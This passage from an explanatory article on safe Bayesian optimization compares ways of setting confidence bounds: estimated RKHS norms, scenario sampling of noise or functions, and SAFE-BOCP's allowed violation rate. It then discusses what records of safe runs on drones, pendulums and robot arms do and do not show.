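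One test of the estimate used 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10. The algorithm set the limit too low for only two of them, while the guarantee allowed about 20. But the test functions, like those the algorithm uses for comparison, were sums of kernel bumps at random places, and the function that describes a real machine may not resemble them.

Tokmak and colleagues also let the limit vary from place to place. A barely unstable controller can perform far worse than a barely stable one, so a function may have a huge norm overall and still be smooth where the algorithm explores. The algorithm therefore estimates separate norms for small cubes around each measurement. It can also place a finer grid in each cube, which helps when there are many parameters.

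They tested this on six simulated control tasks with up to eight parameters, including a lunar lander exposed to wind that its original controller had not experienced. The algorithm improved the reward on all six without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt with a low norm limit often violated the threshold, for example by crashing the lander. With a high limit, it mostly explored little or stopped early. On a real Furuta pendulum, which was also used to test GoSafe, the new algorithm improved the controller considerably in 30 safe trials.

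The user no longer guesses B but still decides how to generate the random functions. In these experiments, the coefficients of the bumps lay between −1 and 1, and a wider range would have produced higher norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption amounts to a prior belief about f. Their theorem covers functions that are typical of the chosen random ones, whereas SafeOpt's covers any function below the norm limit.

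### Sampling the noise or the whole function

The 2025 method draws on the scenario approach, a technique from control engineering. An engineer who can't bound an unknown quantity takes many samples of it and chooses a limit that covers all or nearly all of them. If the real quantity comes from the same distribution as the samples, the limit will probably cover it too. Two more recent methods apply this idea at different steps.

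*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* samples only the noise. Most valid formulas for β require noise that is of similar size at every decision and whose extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. This method requires only a program that can generate realistic noise. At each trial, it draws a set of noise values and uses the largest as the limit. For one function, keeping the limit's probability of failure to at most 10%, with 99.9% confidence over the whole run, requires 71 draws at the first trial and 171 at the 200th.

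In one simulation, the noise grew with the setting and had frequent extreme values. The new method stayed safe, but SafeOpt with ordinary bounds did not. However, the ordinary bounds assumed a noise size of 0.00001, and the real noise was thousands of times larger over most of the range. Almost any realistic noise limit would have done better.

The method also doesn't solve the harder problem, because it still assumes a known RKHS norm. In a test on a simulated robot arm, the experimenters set the norm to 1, and all 200 trials were safe. The theorem limits the number of trials only if β grows slowly enough. It did in the arm test, but the paper doesn't prove that it does in general.

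*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* samples whole functions instead of relying on the norm. The user specifies building blocks and a probability distribution for their coefficients. The algorithm draws random combinations, adjusts each to fit the measurements, and uses the lowest and highest values at each decision as the bounds. The building blocks can include steps, so the method can represent a machine whose performance drops suddenly at some setting. A Lipschitz constant can't describe such a machine, and common kernels handle it poorly.

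The theorem for the basic version requires many samples because it treats the upper and lower bound at every decision as separate unknowns. Keeping the chance of a wrong bound at a given trial below 10%, with 99.9% confidence, takes about 2,500 samples for one function on a grid of 100 decisions, and about 103,000 for a reward and one constraint on a 50 × 50 grid. A second version can give tighter bounds by counting only the samples that determine them. On a real Furuta pendulum, the method found a much better controller in 20 trials without a violation.

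As with the estimated norm, the guarantee applies only if the true function behaves like a draw from the user's distribution. This assumption is easier to inspect than a norm limit. An engineer can plot a few dozen samples and see whether the machine could plausibly respond that way, but the plot can't show whether the distribution leaves out a rare, dangerous shape.

### Allowing a fixed share of violations

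All these methods try to prevent every violation, and each has to assume something about f. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) assumes only that the seeds are safe, but in return allows a fraction α of the trials to be unsafe. It uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that correct a model's uncertainty estimates by checking how often the model has been wrong.

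Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, sets β from a running score that rises after each unsafe trial and falls after each safe one. Suppose a run has 50 trials, α is 0.3 and the score starts at 0. With the step size used in the experiments, an unsafe trial adds 1.45 and a safe one subtracts 0.55.

| Latest result | Score | β |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1.45 | Infinite (only seeds allowed) |
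| Safe | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| Safe | 0.35 | 0.5 |

When β is 0, the algorithm tries any decision whose estimated value is above the threshold, without a margin. Once the score reaches 1, the algorithm may try only the seeds, which are safe, so the score must fall. The score therefore has an upper limit, so at most α times the total number of trials are unsafe, for any function and any kernel.

This guarantee assumes that the user can tell without error whether a trial was safe. When measurements are noisy, the algorithm also counts a trial as unsafe if its result is only slightly above the threshold. For example, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, 25 trials and a required reliability of 90%, any result less than 0.26 above the threshold counts as unsafe. The user must know how often large errors occur, or have a sample of the noise to estimate this from.

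In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with a length scale three times too long, SAFE-BOCP stayed within its allowed violation rate of α = 0.3 and reached 97.5% of the best possible value by trial 20. SafeOpt, which aims for no violations, had a violation rate above 30% for part of the run and levelled off at 94.5% of the best possible value. When the kernel and the norm limit were both correct, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials and performed nearly as well as SAFE-BOCP with α = 0.1.

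An allowance of 30% means up to 15 unsafe trials out of 50. This is acceptable for film recommendations, one of the paper's applications, but not for a brain stimulator. SAFE-BOCP also ignores the severity of violations, so a setting slightly below the threshold and one that destroys the machine count equally against the allowance.

### What a record of safe runs can show

People who use fixed factors can cite experiments that stayed safe. The first drone experiment tested 30 controllers without a violation, GoSafe never let the pendulum fall, and GoSafeOpt ran 150 trials on a real robot arm without a collision. Fiedler and colleagues accept that such results show the heuristic is useful. The experiments also found good settings, which they might not have done in the same number of trials with valid bounds.

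However, the 150 trials are weaker evidence of safety than 150 independent trials would be. The trials within a run share one machine, one kernel and one β, so if the bounds hold for that machine, they will probably all be safe. Counting runs is therefore better, and the arm experiment had three. If three independent runs all succeed, the failure rate per run could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. After 20 successful runs, it could be as high as 14%. At the average failure rate that Fiedler and colleagues measured for β = 2, there is a 45% chance that 20 runs are all safe.

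The published record also includes some failures, such as the few unsafe trials in GoSafeOpt's first simulated task, but experimenters may be less likely to publish a run that ended in a crash. They choose kernels and thresholds with knowledge of the machine, and a threshold with a built-in margin hides small violations. An engineer with the same experience can reasonably expect similar results on a similar robot, but the published results are weak evidence about a new kind of machine or an unusual patient.

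If someone found a good β by trial and error, the safety record should also include the unsafe trials made during that search. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt and its relatives, as used in practice, are "cautious" algorithms and do not enforce a hard safety limit. That may be enough for a robot that can survive an occasional fall.

### The price in measurements

The earlier example with a norm limit of 10 shows how much valid bounds can slow exploration. With β = 2, a single measurement of the seed puts the lower bound 0.2 below the estimate. With the valid formula, getting that close takes about 50 measurements of the seed, because the interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of measurements.

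For a drone with five-second flights, 50 measurements take about four minutes, so the user has little reason to give up the guarantee to save time. For a mobile-network antenna that needs a day for each measurement, certifying the first new setting would take seven weeks. Its operator could use LoSBO if they know the sensitivity to tilt well enough to supply L, or use SAFE-BOCP and accept a fixed share of days with poor coverage. A fixed β would also be quick, but it would not guarantee a limit on the number of bad days.
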